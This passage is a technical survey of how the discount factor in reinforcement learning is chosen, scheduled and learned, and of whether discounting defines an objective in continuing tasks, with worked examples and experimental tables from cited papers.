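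The bound is very loose. For a task with 10 states and 2 actions, with γₑ = 0.99, 95 per cent confidence and all 1,024 policies counted as candidates, the bound is lowest at an effective horizon of about √n/10 steps, so a hundred times as much data justifies a horizon ten times as long. With n = 10,000 samples of every pair, the best horizon is about 10 steps. Even at that horizon, the bound allows a loss of 95M, when no policy could lose more than 100M. The bound therefore explains why the best γ should rise with the amount of data, but a designer couldn't use it to choose γ.

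Jiang and colleagues measured the size of the effect in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 10 states and 2 actions, where each action could lead to any of five randomly chosen states. The agent saw between 5 and 50 trajectories of ten random actions each, estimated rewards and transitions from them, and planned with values of γ from 0 to 0.99. The loss, evaluated at γ = 0.99, was a U-shaped function of the γ used for planning. The average best planning γ rose with the amount of data but stayed below about 0.65, which gives an effective horizon of less than three steps, compared with 100 steps at the evaluation γ.

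Most practical tasks probably need a much higher γ than that. In these environments, an action can lead to any of half the states, so its effects fade within a few steps and a short horizon leaves out little of them.

The same pattern appeared when the model was accurate but the search was limited. Jiang and colleagues ran UCT, an algorithm that simulates possible futures from the current state, on a task where a robot collects rocks. UCT always earned the most reward at an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased as they raised the number of simulated trajectories from 5,000 to 100,000.

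*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports the U-shape for three remedies: a lower γ, more random exploration and simpler policies. The curves for γ and random exploration were so similar that exploration may also work by shortening the horizon, since a chain of random actions makes later states harder to predict. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) analyses a related trade-off for agents that learn from expert demonstrations, where the setting is the length of the demonstrations rather than γ. Longer demonstrations expose the agent to more varied histories, and under some conditions an intermediate length gives the best guarantee.

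### A lower γ as a penalty on large values

Jiang's argument concerns agents that plan with a model. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found an exact counterpart for temporal-difference learning, which uses no model. A regulariser is anything that helps keep a learning algorithm from fitting its data too closely, often by adding a penalty for large numbers.

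With learning discount γ, the update moves V(s) by α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]. Taking out a factor of γ/γₑ turns this into

α(γ/γₑ) · [(γₑ/γ)R + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)·V(s)]

Without its last term, the bracket is the ordinary update at the evaluation discount γₑ, with rewards multiplied by γₑ/γ. The last term pulls the estimate towards zero and has the same effect as a penalty of λV(s)² with λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ). When γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, rewards are multiplied by 1.1 and λ is 0.05. Lowering γ to 0.5 raises λ to 0.49.

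For example, a single state with a reward of 1 per step has a value of 100 at γ = 0.99. The penalised update settles where 1.1 + 0.99V − V − 0.1V = 0, which gives V = 10, the value at γ = 0.9. The equivalence also holds for neural networks, because both versions of the update multiply the bracketed term by the same gradient.

The penalty discourages large estimates that rest on a few lucky samples. But the agent applies it only when it updates a state, so rarely visited states are penalized little and unvisited states not at all. Amit and colleagues therefore expected a lower γ to help most when the data covers all states about equally, and results on small simulated grids with γₑ = 0.99 supported this. A lower γ also helped more when data was scarce and when the environment mixed slowly, meaning that the agent's starting point affected its position for a long time. A short sample covers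 less of such an environment. An ordinary penalty on the squared parameters worked about as well as a lower γ on these grids.

They then trained simulated robots on at most 200,000 steps of experience with TD3, a method that learns a policy and critics together, and judged them by undiscounted reward. With all 200,000 steps, values of γ around 0.99 did best. With fewer steps, lower values generally did better, such as 0.8 in a four-legged walking task. Results varied widely between robots, and the parameter penalty sometimes helped more than a lower γ and sometimes less.

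The uneven penalty has a counterpart in planning. *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) shows that lowering γ gives the same optimal policy as keeping it at its original value, γₑ, and altering the estimated transitions. In the altered model, the next state is drawn from the estimated probabilities with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε from a fixed distribution that ignores the current state and action. The fixed distribution adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it does not affect the choice between them. The optimal policy is therefore the same as in the original model with a discount of (1 − ε)γₑ.

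Statisticians mix a fixed distribution into an estimate to express a prior belief, usually as a number of imaginary observations. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 corresponds to giving the fixed distribution a weight of ε = 1/11. That weight amounts to one imaginary observation for a state-action pair with 10 real observations, and 100 for a pair with 1,000. A lower γ therefore adds the most imaginary data where the agent already has the most real data. In *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024) call this an unintended consequence and propose setting the strength of the regularization separately for each state-action pair.

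### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning the agent learns only from recorded experience. If it overestimates an action that the data hardly covers, it cannot correct the mistake by trying the action. Designers usually add a safeguard, such as keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour or lowering the values of uncertain actions.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, find two uses for a lower γ here. When a safeguard is already in place and the dataset is small or covers good behaviour poorly, a lower γ acts as a regulariser, and their bound has the same two opposing parts as the one for planning. They tested this on a two-legged walker, using 50 recordings of moderately good walking and a growing number of fragments of random behaviour. The table gives scores, on a scale of roughly 0 to 100,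 for TD3+BC, a version of TD3 that stays close to the recorded actions.

| Random fragments added | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.0 | 52.2 |
| 10 | 60.9 | 45.7 |
| 50 | 4.3 | 46.8 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 46.6 |

The lower γ reduced the score by about ten points on clean data, but on the noisiest data it allowed the agent to walk instead of failing. The averages come from only three runs, but a gap of 40 points is hard to attribute to chance. The same change of γ made almost no difference to TD3+BC on halfcheetah, a simulated running animal. The best γ was higher with more recordings, as Jiang and colleagues also found, and when the other safeguard was stronger.

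They also use a low γ as a safeguard even when data is plentiful. Suppose that at each step, with probability ε, an adversary picks the next state regardless of the agent's action. The adversary always picks the worst state, which again adds the same amount to every action's value. An agent that plans for this worst case therefore behaves as if its discount were (1 − ε)γₑ, so lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.95 guards against an adversary that picks the next state on about 4 per cent of steps.

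With a set of several critics as the only other safeguard, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 raised the score for a simulated hand manipulating a pen from 3.6 to 97.1. The score for moving an object to a target stayed near zero at both values. Hu and colleagues found the method weaker than the best offline algorithms, which they attribute to its use of the same γ for actions that the data covers well and actions that it doesn't.

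### Tasks whose best γ is high, low or in between

The best discount for learning can differ from the evaluation discount even with unlimited data. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) showed this with small tasks in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*. They scored each agent by its undiscounted reward over 12 steps and worked out the optimal policy at each γ, so estimation error played no part.

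- In task A the agent has to accept a small penalty to reach a large reward later. High values of γ did best.
- In task B there is a large reward and a smaller one. With a high γ the agent goes for the large one first, which makes its route too long to collect both in 12 steps. With a low γ it takes the smaller one first and collects both.
- In task C wind pushes the agent to the left 40 per cent of the time, and it must weigh the risk of being blown into a penalty against a longer detour. An intermediate γ did best.

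Task B is weaker evidence than it appears that γ is just a setting. Although the score contains no discounting, a low γ scores best because it happens to favour the shorter route. The best route depends on how many steps remain, which the agent's policy can't take into account because it depends only on position. If the state included the time left, undiscounted planning would find the right route.

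Van Seijen and colleagues studied why low values of γ often fail in practice, using a chain of 50 states with rewards only at the two ends. Always moving left is optimal in this task for every γ, so any failure had to come from the learning process. Every γ worked when each state had a separate entry. When neighbouring states shared features, performance collapsed below a certain γ, even though the features could still represent the correct values exactly. This threshold was higher when more states shared a feature.

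Experiments count against the common explanation that a low γ hurts performance by making the action gap (the difference in value between the best action and the next best) too small. Multiplying all rewards by 100 widens the gap, but it didn't help. The gap's size relative to the values doesn't seem to be the problem either, because adding 100 to every value shrinks that relative size and didn't make performance worse.

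Their explanation is that the gaps differ too much between states. Suppose the only reward is +1 at the left end and moves never fail. From d steps away, moving left is worth γ to the power d − 1 and moving right γ to the power d + 1, so each extra step of distance multiplies the gap by γ. Over 48 steps the gap shrinks to 62 per cent of its size at γ = 0.99, to 0.6 per cent at 0.9, and to about four parts in a quadrillion at 0.5. A method that minimises squared error may leave errors of similar size everywhere, and an error that is harmless near the reward would then be large enough to reverse the choice further away. They offer this effect of errors as a possible mechanism that still needs testing.

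Taking logarithms makes the gap between the two values the same, −2 ln γ, at every distance. Van Seijen and colleagues therefore store values as c·ln(x + γᵏ) + d, where x is the ordinary value, c and d adjust the scale and starting point, and k sets roughly how many steps from a reward the agent can still tell values apart. When outcomes are random, the average of their logarithms is lower than the logarithm of their average, so the algorithm first averages ordinary values and then moves the stored logarithm towards the logarithm of that average. Negative numbers have no logarithm, so the algorithm learns gains and losses separately and subtracts the losses from the gains. When values are stored in a table, the method provably converges to the same values as Q-learning, and on the chain it learned well even at low γ.

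They also added the mapping to DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, and trained it on 55 Atari games. In tuning on six of the games, γ = 0.99 was best for standard DQN and 0.96 for the modified one, which cuts the effective horizon from 100 decisions to 25. The modified agent performed strongly at 0.96, but values such as 0.5 and 0.1 brought no further gain. They doubt that a better match between the discounted objective and the score explains the whole improvement. They had also tuned an earlier version of the algorithm, which lacked the correction for random outcomes.

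### When a lower γ changes the best policy

On the chain, the policy that is best at γ = 0.5 is also best at 0.99, so nobody could object to a designer using whichever value makes learning faster. The dispute is about tasks where the best policy changes with γ, as it does for the two loops when γ falls below about 0.84. In those cases, lowering γ that far has a drawback that more experience won't remove.

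A designer who defends discounting as an aid to learning therefore has to judge the agent at the evaluation discount. Even an agent that circles the left loop looks excellent when judged by its own discounted return. The designer also has to compare the agent with a high-γ agent given the same amount of data. Jiang and colleagues made such a comparison from data alone, using three-fold cross-validation, which plans on part of the data and tests the plan on the rest. Their results came close to those of the best fixed γ at every data size. They warn that the test is biased when the held-out part is small, because a short-sighted policy may then look better than it is.

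The designer should also be willing to raise γ as data accumulates. An ordinary prior's influence fades as data grows. A prior worth ten imaginary observations matters beside ten real ones but hardly at all beside ten thousand. The influence of a fixed low γ doesn't fade, because the number of imaginary observations it stands for grows with the data. Designers can respond with schedules that raise γ during training, which the next section covers, or with local penalties of the kind Rathnam and colleagues propose.

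Scarce data is a weak reason to set γ to 0.99 when an agent can play a simulated game for as long as its designer likes. A stronger reason is that the agent's neural network learns badly at higher values, but this depends on the algorithm. In the Atari tuning runs, storing values as logarithms was enough to move the best γ from 0.99 to 0.96, even though the games and their scoring stayed the same.

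## How designers choose, schedule and learn the discount factor

DQN, the agent DeepMind published in 2015, learned to play 49 Atari games from screen images and used γ = 0.99 in all of them. Its designers called discounting a standard assumption and chose their settings by informal search on a handful of games. The games differ greatly in pace and scoring, so the horizon of about 7 seconds that this γ implies is unlikely to match the task in every game.

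### Longer horizons in later agents

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that it beat the world champions in April 2019. OpenAI raised γ during training. In one 2018 run, γ rose from 0.998 to 0.9997, and *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives a later value of 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984. A step lasts about 0.13 seconds of game time, so these three values correspond to horizons of about 1, 7 and 14 minutes.

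The stated reason for the high γ was to favour destroying towers and winning over short-term gains such as kills. At the start of an average game, which lasts 40 minutes, the reward for winning has about 5 per cent of its full weight at the highest of the three values, 0.4 per cent at 0.9997 and almost none at 0.998. Dota's rules count a late win as much as an early one, so even the highest value gives a late win far less weight than the rules do.

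DeepMind's Agent57, from 2020, was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. It trained a family of policies, each with its own γ, from 0.99 to 0.9999, and its own exploration bonus. At the start of each episode, a bandit algorithm (a rule for choosing among options with unknown payoffs) picked a policy based on the policies' recent undiscounted scores. The horizon could therefore differ between games and between stages of training. Because each γ was paired with an exploration bonus, the bandit's choices don't show which γ was best on its own.

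### Raising γ on a schedule

François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a rising γ on DQN. After every 250,000 steps they set

new γ = 1 − 0.98(1 − old γ)

which lengthens the effective horizon by about 2 per cent. γ reached 0.99 after 20 million steps, which implies a start near 0.95 and a horizon of 20 decisions. The comparison runs used 0.99 throughout.

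At 20 million steps, the schedule had raised the average score in Q-bert from 7,960 to 13,031, with smaller gains in Enduro and Beam Rider and almost no change in Breakout. Seaquest's average also rose, but only because two of its five runs scored more than twice as high as any fixed-γ run. The other three scored below every fixed-γ run. François-Lavet and colleagues suggest that a low γ reduces exploration and can trap the agent in a mediocre strategy. By 50 million steps, the fixed-γ agent had almost caught up in Q-bert, scoring 12,958 against 13,997, so most of the early lead there came from faster learning.

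A supporter of the task view could accept this schedule, since both agents end with the same γ, but would find it harder to explain why γ had to stop at 0.99. When François-Lavet and colleagues let γ keep rising, scores fell sharply and the value estimates became far too high. Q-learning tends to overestimate because it takes the maximum of several noisy estimates. If every target is too high by b, the error accumulates through later targets to b/(1 − γ), which is 20b at γ = 0.95, 100b at 0.99 and 1,000b at 0.999. Agent57 later used values up to 0.9999 on the same games, so the limit came from DQN rather than the games.

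### Learning γ by gradient

A designer can also let the agent adjust γ while it learns. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, treat γ as a parameter with a gradient of its own. Each round has an inner update, which changes the agent, and an outer update, which changes γ:

1. The agent takes a stretch of experience and updates its network parameters from θ to θ′, using returns computed with the current γ.
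2. The algorithm calculates how a small change in γ would have changed θ′.
3. On a different stretch of experience, it calculates how a small change in θ′ would affect a separate objective, J′, whose returns use a fixed discount γ′.
4. It multiplies the two results and moves γ in the direction that improves J′.

By the chain rule, the gradient in the last step is

∂J′/∂γ = (∂J′/∂θ′) · (∂θ′/∂γ)

In the Atari experiments, the second factor covered only the latest update, so the method could miss a γ whose benefits take many updates to appear. Changing γ also makes the critic's estimates out of date, because they are based on the old horizon. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the policy and the critic the current γ as an extra input. Without this input, the agent did worse than one with a fixed γ.

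They added the method to IMPALA, a large-scale actor-critic agent, and trained it on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames. The table gives median scores as a percentage of human performance, for episodes that start either from a point in human play or after a few idle moves.

| | Human starts | Idle starts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed γ = 0.99 | 144 | 192 |
| Learned γ, with γ′ = 0.99 | 233 | 281 |
| Fixed γ = 0.995 | 212 | 257 |
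| Learned γ, with γ′ = 0.995 | 268 | 276 |

Learning γ helped in all four comparisons. But raising the fixed γ from 0.99 to 0.995 gave about three quarters of the gain that learning γ gave at γ′ = 0.99.

The outer objective needs its own discount, γ′, because a return computed with γ is not a sound measure of how good γ is. If every step gives a reward of 1, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the return from 10 to 100 without any change in behaviour. If every step gives a reward of −1, the return is highest at γ = 0. A fixed γ′ prevents this, but the designer has to choose its value. With γ′ = 0.8 in the task with two loops, even an outer update that worked perfectly would favour the poorer left loop.

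Xu and colleagues say that the outer settings should ideally be a good proxy for the agent's true objective, and that in practice designers pick reasonable values. They checked their own choice of γ′ against the game score, which is undiscounted.

A learned γ may have little to do with preferences about time. Xu and colleagues used a ten-step prediction task that alternates between a reliable reward of 0.1 and a random reward that averages zero. They let γ differ between states and set the outer objective's discount factor, γ′, to 1, so that objective weighted rewards equally regardless of delay. The algorithm still learned a low γ in the noisy states and a high γ in the others.

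### A separate γ for each state

In preliminary tests on the Atari games, Xu and colleagues found no significant benefit from letting γ vary by state. Wang and colleagues had more success with AdaGamma, which adds a small neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a γ, usually between 0.9 and 0.999. This γ replaces the constant in the critic's target, R + γ(s)V(s′).

If this network is trained in the obvious way, by minimising the critic's squared error, it can reduce the error by shrinking γ(s). A smaller γ(s) leaves less of the future to predict, because γ(s) multiplies the part of the target that depends on later values. On a simulated navigation task, this method gave nearly every state a γ of about 0.911.

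AdaGamma instead compares the one-step estimate with a return over several steps, usually five, computed with a separate reference discount. If the next reward is 1, the critic values the next state at 50, and the five-step return is 48, the best fit is γ(s) = 47/50 = 0.94. Lowering γ(s) further would increase the error. With this objective, the average γ on the navigation task was 0.971, and its spread across states was about 15 times as large. Three extra penalties keep γ near a target value, limit its variation and discourage extreme values. Removing all three didn't bring back the collapse, so the comparison with the longer return prevents it.

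If the critic's values were exact for the reference discount, the best-fitting discount would equal the reference discount in every state (ignoring the bonus for random behaviour that some algorithms add). The learned differences between states therefore reflect disagreement between one-step and five-step estimates. They are useful for judging where the critic is reliable, but they don't measure when anyone wants rewards to arrive.

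Wang and colleagues added AdaGamma to PPO and to SAC, an actor-critic algorithm that rewards some randomness in behaviour. The table compares AdaGamma's average rewards with those from the usual γ = 0.99 and from the best constant γ they tried.

| Task and algorithm | γ = 0.99 | Best constant γ | AdaGamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, SAC | 5,371 | 6,346 (γ = 0.98) | 6,908 |
| Ant, SAC | 3,101 | 3,779 (γ = 0.975) | 4,130 |
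| Navigation, SAC | 27.8 | 28.0 (γ = 0.98) | 28.3 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 412 | 456 (γ = 0.995) | 477 |
| Ant, PPO | 990 | 1,065 (γ = 0.998) | 1,172 |
| Navigation, PPO | 22.6 | 25.7 (γ = 0.999) | 26.3 |

AdaGamma came first in every row, but in four of the six a better constant discount factor would have given more than 60 per cent of the improvement. With five runs per method, some of the remaining differences are well within the noise. On Ant with SAC, for example, AdaGamma leads the best constant by about 350 points, but its standard deviation is 1,155.

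Wang and colleagues report the average γ that AdaGamma learned on four tasks. It was similar for SAC and PPO on three of them. On the fourth, a simulated robot called Ant, it was 0.973 with SAC and 0.999 with PPO, which means horizons of 37 and 1,000 steps. If the learned γ measured a property of the task, the two values should have matched.

The reference discount is also less fixed than Xu's γ′. In the full version of AdaGamma, it drifts towards the average of the learned values, so those values influence the standard used to judge them. On the navigation task with SAC, the learned average ended at 0.9989 with a drifting reference and at 0.971 with the reference held at 0.98. The runs with the fixed reference were shorter, which may explain part of the gap.

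### The same task with different algorithms

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, studied a problem whose evaluation discount is 1. Their agents control a genetic algorithm that searches for a hidden string of n bits, a standard test problem called OneMax. At each step, the agent decides how many new candidate strings to try, and its reward is the gain in correct bits minus the number of evaluations used. The agent is ultimately judged by the total number of evaluations.

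A good policy takes about 67 steps at n = 50 and 150 at n = 100, so the longer episodes exceed the 100-step horizon of γ = 0.99. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that this explained why agents did well on small problems and poorly on larger ones. They tested five values of γ with DDQN, a version of DQN that overestimates action values less. The figures below are evaluations per bit at n = 300 for the best policy found, so lower is better. A policy derived from theory needs 6.30, and the optimal policy needs 5.75.

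| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.995 | γ = 0.9998 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 8.21 | 8.62 | 7.20 | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Reward with a negative constant added | 7.26 | 5.99 | 6.19 | 6.37 | 6.28 |

With the original reward, removing the discount worked best, although learning remained fairly unstable. The second row shows the results of adding the same negative number to every reward. This lowers the true values below the network's initial guesses, so actions the agent hasn't tried look attractive and it explores more. The best γ then fell to 0.99, which also gave the fastest and steadiest learning. Adding b to every reward can shift values by up to 100b at γ = 0.99 and 5,000b at γ = 0.9998, and Nguyen and colleagues suspect that shifts this large disrupt learning. The evidence for this is mixed, since the network's gradients grew large at γ = 0.99 too and didn't explode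 even at γ = 1.

PPO gained almost nothing from a higher γ with the original reward. The variance of its returns stayed near 20 at γ = 0.99 but climbed steeply with episode length at γ = 1, for the reason given in the section on discounting as an aid to learning. An automatic search over seven of PPO's settings chose γ = 0.986. The settings it found made training steadier but did not produce better policies for larger problems. Although the goal was the same in all these experiments, the most useful γ depended on the algorithm and on a constant in the reward.

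### What a better γ is better at

The lowest values come from *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography*, in which Théberge, Descoteaux and colleagues (2023) trained agents to trace nerve fibres through the brain's white matter in MRI scans. Each step earns more reward the better it lines up with the local fibre direction and the previous step. For each algorithm and experiment, they ran a grid search over γ and other settings and kept the combination with the highest rate of valid connections, which are traced lines that join two regions that really are connected.

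For most agents, the searches gave a γ between 0.5 and 0.85. At 0.75 millimetres a step, these values give horizons of 1.5 to 5 millimetres, while the lines are 20 to 200 millimetres long. Théberge and colleagues suggest that low values discourage a form of cheating. An agent earns reward for every well-aligned step, so it can gain by turning round inside the white matter and continuing to trace instead of finishing the line. It loses some reward at first, because its steps don't follow the fibres while it turns.

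Suppose that finishing earns 1, while turning round earns nothing for 12 steps and then 1 per step indefinitely. Turning round is worth γ¹²/(1 − γ), which is about 0.95 at γ = 0.85 and 89 at γ = 0.99, so an agent with γ = 0.85 finishes the line and one with γ = 0.99 loops. Théberge and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately, but they found that the agents with the highest total reward were not always the best at tracing fibres.

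Looping therefore increases the undiscounted reward, and a designer who judged agents by that reward would choose a high γ. The searches selected low values because they scored agents on valid connections, which the reward measures poorly. A low γ can thus compensate for a badly designed reward, but a designer can also improve the reward itself. Adding a bonus of 10 for reaching the grey matter, where fibres end, raised the rate of valid connections on two of the datasets, though the lines then covered less of the true fibre bundles.

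A performance measure separate from the reward can still depend on a choice of time period. Wang and colleagues tested AdaGamma on a delivery platform run by JD Logistics, where it chose coupons for half of about a million users while ordinary SAC chose them for the rest. Over four weeks, AdaGamma produced more orders per user with nearly the same spending on coupons. Each weekly measurement covered the previous seven days. A policy that led users to place the following quarter's orders early would also have scored well, and a platform with no planned end has no final total of orders that would show the difference.

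## The argument that discounting gives a never-ending task no objective

A never-ending task has no final total reward, so the designer needs another way to rank policies. Discounted values stay finite however long the task lasts, but Naik and colleagues argue that these values fail to rank policies once the agent relies on function approximation. They conclude that discounted reinforcement learning in a continuing task is not an optimisation problem.

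### Why there may be no best policy

An optimisation problem needs a set of candidates and a function that gives each candidate one number. Here the candidates are policies. In an episodic task, the number is the expected total reward of an episode. In a continuing task with discounting, the usual definition supplies no single number. A policy π* is optimal if

v_π*(s) ≥ v_π(s) for every state s and every policy π

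This definition compares policies state by state, so it gives only a partial order. If one policy has the higher value in some states and a second policy has it in the others, neither is better by this definition.

Suppose a robot works in two rooms, A and B, and chooses action x or y at every step. Action x earns 10 in A and nothing in B, and the robot's next step is in A with probability 0.2. Action y earns 2 in A and 3 in B, and the next step is in A with probability 0.5. At γ = 0.9, three of the possible policies have these values:

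| Policy | Value from A | Value from B | Reward per step in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always x | 28 | 18 | 2.0 |
| Always y | 24.5 | 25.5 | 2.5 |
| x in A, y in B | 60.3 | 54.8 | 5.7 |

The first two policies are not comparable, but this is not a problem if the robot keeps a table, because the third policy beats both of them in both rooms. Bellman and Dreyfus proved in 1959 that with a table, at least one policy always has the highest value in every state. Naik (2024), in *Demystifying Discounting*, adds that an agent with a table can start from any policy and improve it until it is optimal, so the agent never has to choose between incomparable policies.

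Suppose the robot's neural network receives the same features in both rooms, so the robot has to behave the same way in both. The third policy is then no longer available. Of the first two, always choosing x is better from A, and always choosing y is better from B. Choosing at random between the actions raises both values, but the value from A is highest if the robot chooses x on 56 per cent of steps, and the value from B is highest at 37 per cent. The "best representable policy" is therefore undefined, because no available policy is best from both rooms.

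Naik and colleagues expect this to be normal in large tasks, where the network usually can't represent the optimal policy. They also think continuing tasks with function approximation matter most for AI, because the world is too large for tables and a long-lived agent usually can't reset to where it began. They consider some tasks that are called episodic to be effectively continuing because their episodes are extremely long.

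### Averaging over the states the agent visits

A weighted average of the discounted values would give each policy one number. The designer would have to choose the weights, which determine whether A or B matters more when the robot can't do its best in both.

One natural choice is the share of time that the agent spends in each state. Under a fixed policy, these shares usually settle down to a stationary distribution d, which satisfies

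d(s′) = Σ d(s)·P(s, s′) for every state s′

Here P(s, s′) is the probability that the agent moves from s to s′ under the policy, and Σ adds up over all states s. If the agent's current state follows this distribution, so does its next state. The average reward is

r̄ = Σ d(s)·r(s)

where r(s) is the expected reward for one step from s. The policy "always x" spends 20 per cent of its steps in A, so its average reward is 0.2 × 10 = 2.

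A policy has a single average reward only if its long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it starts. Naik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward*, gives an example with two separate loops in which the same policy earns +1 per step forever from one starting point and −1 from another. To exclude such cases, Naik assumes that each policy has only one stationary distribution.

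Let J be the average of a policy's discounted values, weighted by its stationary distribution. Replacing each value with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives

J = Σ d(s)·[r(s) + γ Σ P(s, s′)·v(s′)]

J = r̄ + γ Σ d(s′)·v(s′)

J = r̄ + γJ

The second line follows from the definition of d, and the third from the definition of J. Solving for J gives

J = r̄/(1 − γ)

For "always x", the weighted average is 0.2 × 28 + 0.8 × 18 = 20, which equals 2/(1 − 0.9). For "always y", it is 25. Changing γ, even to 0, would multiply both scores by the same number, so "always y" would still score higher.

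This is because this average counts every reward at every delay. A reward has full weight in the value of the state where the agent earns it, weight γ in the value of the state one step earlier, weight γ² in the one before that, and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), whenever the reward arrives. Naik and colleagues take the identity from earlier work, including a textbook that Sutton co-wrote. They note that it holds for any discount function that is the same in every state and whose weights have a finite sum. Hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum, so the identity doesn't cover them.

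### Why Q-learning still depends on γ

The task with two loops shows that Q-learning doesn't maximise average reward at every γ, although the identity might suggest that it does. The same is true of Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent takes next instead of the best one.

Both algorithms favour the action with the highest discounted value from the current state. They do not account for how that choice changes the share of time the agent spends in other states, which affects J through d. On the two loops at γ = 0.8, the discounted values average 2 over the right loop's states and 1 over the left loop's. At the fork, however, going right is worth 1.22 and going left is worth 1.49, so Q-learning goes left.

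Naik and colleagues conclude that acting greedily on discounted values is a solution method rather than a definition of the problem. They leave open the possibility of an algorithm that estimates discounted values but maximises J, in which case γ would be purely a learning setting.

### Weighting by the starting state

The weights could also be d₀(s), the probability that the agent starts in state s. Then Σ d₀(s)·v(s) gives every policy one number, and γ still affects the ranking. The best representable policy is therefore well defined with function approximation too. So the claim that discounting can't supply an objective for a continuing task is too strong. Naik and colleagues defend in detail the narrower claim that this objective doesn't suit a task that never ends.

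They object that this objective gives too much weight to the start of the agent's run. The agent may never return to its starting states, and the states it meets later may look nothing like them. At one decision a second and γ = 0.99, 99 per cent of the weight falls within the first eight minutes, even if the agent runs for years. If the robot starts in A and must choose between the two fixed policies, "always x" scores higher under this objective than "always y", although in the long run "always x" earns 2 per step and "always y" earns 2.5.

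A designer could choose state weights other than the starting or stationary distribution. Naik and colleagues accept that this could be useful in some applications, but they consider it an extension of the reinforcement learning framework because someone has to tell the agent which states matter.

The objection works well against a γ of 0.99 that a designer has picked out of habit, but it is weaker when there is a reason for the discount. A company that discounts income at 5 per cent a year and installs a controller today wants the highest present value, counted from the plant's current condition. The starting state deserves special weight here because the company makes its decision in that state, and the effective horizon of about 20 years is hardly short. The starting state also matters if γ represents a constant chance of failure and the company replaces each failed machine with a new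 one that starts in the same condition.

Average reward also leaves out temporary losses that the company would care about. If two controllers eventually perform equally well, they have the same average reward, even if one ruins a month's production while it settles down. The objective based on the starting state includes that loss.

Even with a well-founded γ, function approximation limits the set of policies, so the best available policy under this objective can depend on the robot's state when the designer chooses. If the robot starts in A, the best policy chooses x on 56 per cent of steps. If the designer reconsidered when the robot was in B, the best policy under the same γ would choose x on 37 per cent. With a table, constant discounting prevents such changes of plan because one policy is best from every state.

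### The factor that policy-gradient code leaves out

Policy-gradient methods have a theorem for exactly this objective. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to change the policy's parameters so that the discounted return from the starting state rises fastest:

∇J₀ = expected value of Σ γᵗ · ψ(Sₜ, Aₜ) · q(Sₜ, Aₜ)

J₀ is the objective weighted by starting states, and the sum runs over all time steps t from 0. Sₜ and Aₜ are the state and action at step t, q is the discounted value of the action, and ψ is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. Discounting inside q reduces the weight of rewards that come long after the action. The factor γᵗ outside q also discounts the action itself, because an action at step t can only affect rewards from then on.

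Most code keeps the discounting inside q and drops the factor γᵗ. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) examined all eight policy-gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular code library, including PPO and SAC. All eight omitted the factor, and only one of the eight accompanying papers pointed this out. Omitting it is attractive in practice because, at γ = 0.99, the factor would give a decision at step 500 less than 1 per cent of the weight of the first decision, so the agent would learn very little from the second half of a 1,000-step episode.

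*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) reports that researchers have often mistaken the shortened update for the gradient of the discounted objective. Nota and Thomas proved that for every γ below 1, there are tasks in which this update isn't the gradient of any function.

Their counterexample has two decisions. In the first state, the agent either continues to the second state or ends the episode with nothing. In the second state it either collects a reward of 1 or gets nothing. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of continuing and of collecting, each controlled by its own parameter, θ₁ or θ₂, and let p₁′ and p₂′ be the rates at which they rise with those parameters. The shortened update changes the two parameters in proportion to

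F₁ = γ · p₁′ · p₂

F₂ = p₁ · p₂′

If F₁ and F₂ were the slopes of a single function, the rate at which F₁ changes with θ₂ would equal the rate at which F₂ changes with θ₁, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter for a smooth function. The first rate is γp₁′p₂′ and the second is p₁′p₂′. They are equal only at γ = 1, so no function has these slopes when γ is lower.

The agent in this example still learns to collect the reward, since both parts of the update are always positive. But Nota and Thomas also constructed a task in which the update leads to the worst possible policy. One parameter controls every decision, so the agent must favour the same action everywhere, and γ is 0. Always choosing the first action earns 1, then −2, then 100. Always choosing the second earns −1, then 2, then −100. The first action is better whether the objective is the first reward alone or the total.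 The update, however, weights both decisions equally and uses only the reward immediately after each. The second decision pushes the policy towards the second action twice as hard as the first decision pushes it the other way, so the agent ends up with a total of −99. Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist for a γ of 0.99 or higher in tasks with long horizons.

They trace the problem to the weights in the shortened update. The update is a weighted sum of the gradients of the state values, and each weight depends on how often the agent visits that state. The weights change with the policy, but the update treats them as fixed, much as Q-learning leaves out the effect of its choices on d.

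The proof covers the expected update in episodic tasks, with exact action values and data from the current policy. PPO and SAC make further changes to the update, so the result doesn't show that either algorithm as a whole lacks an objective or learns bad policies.

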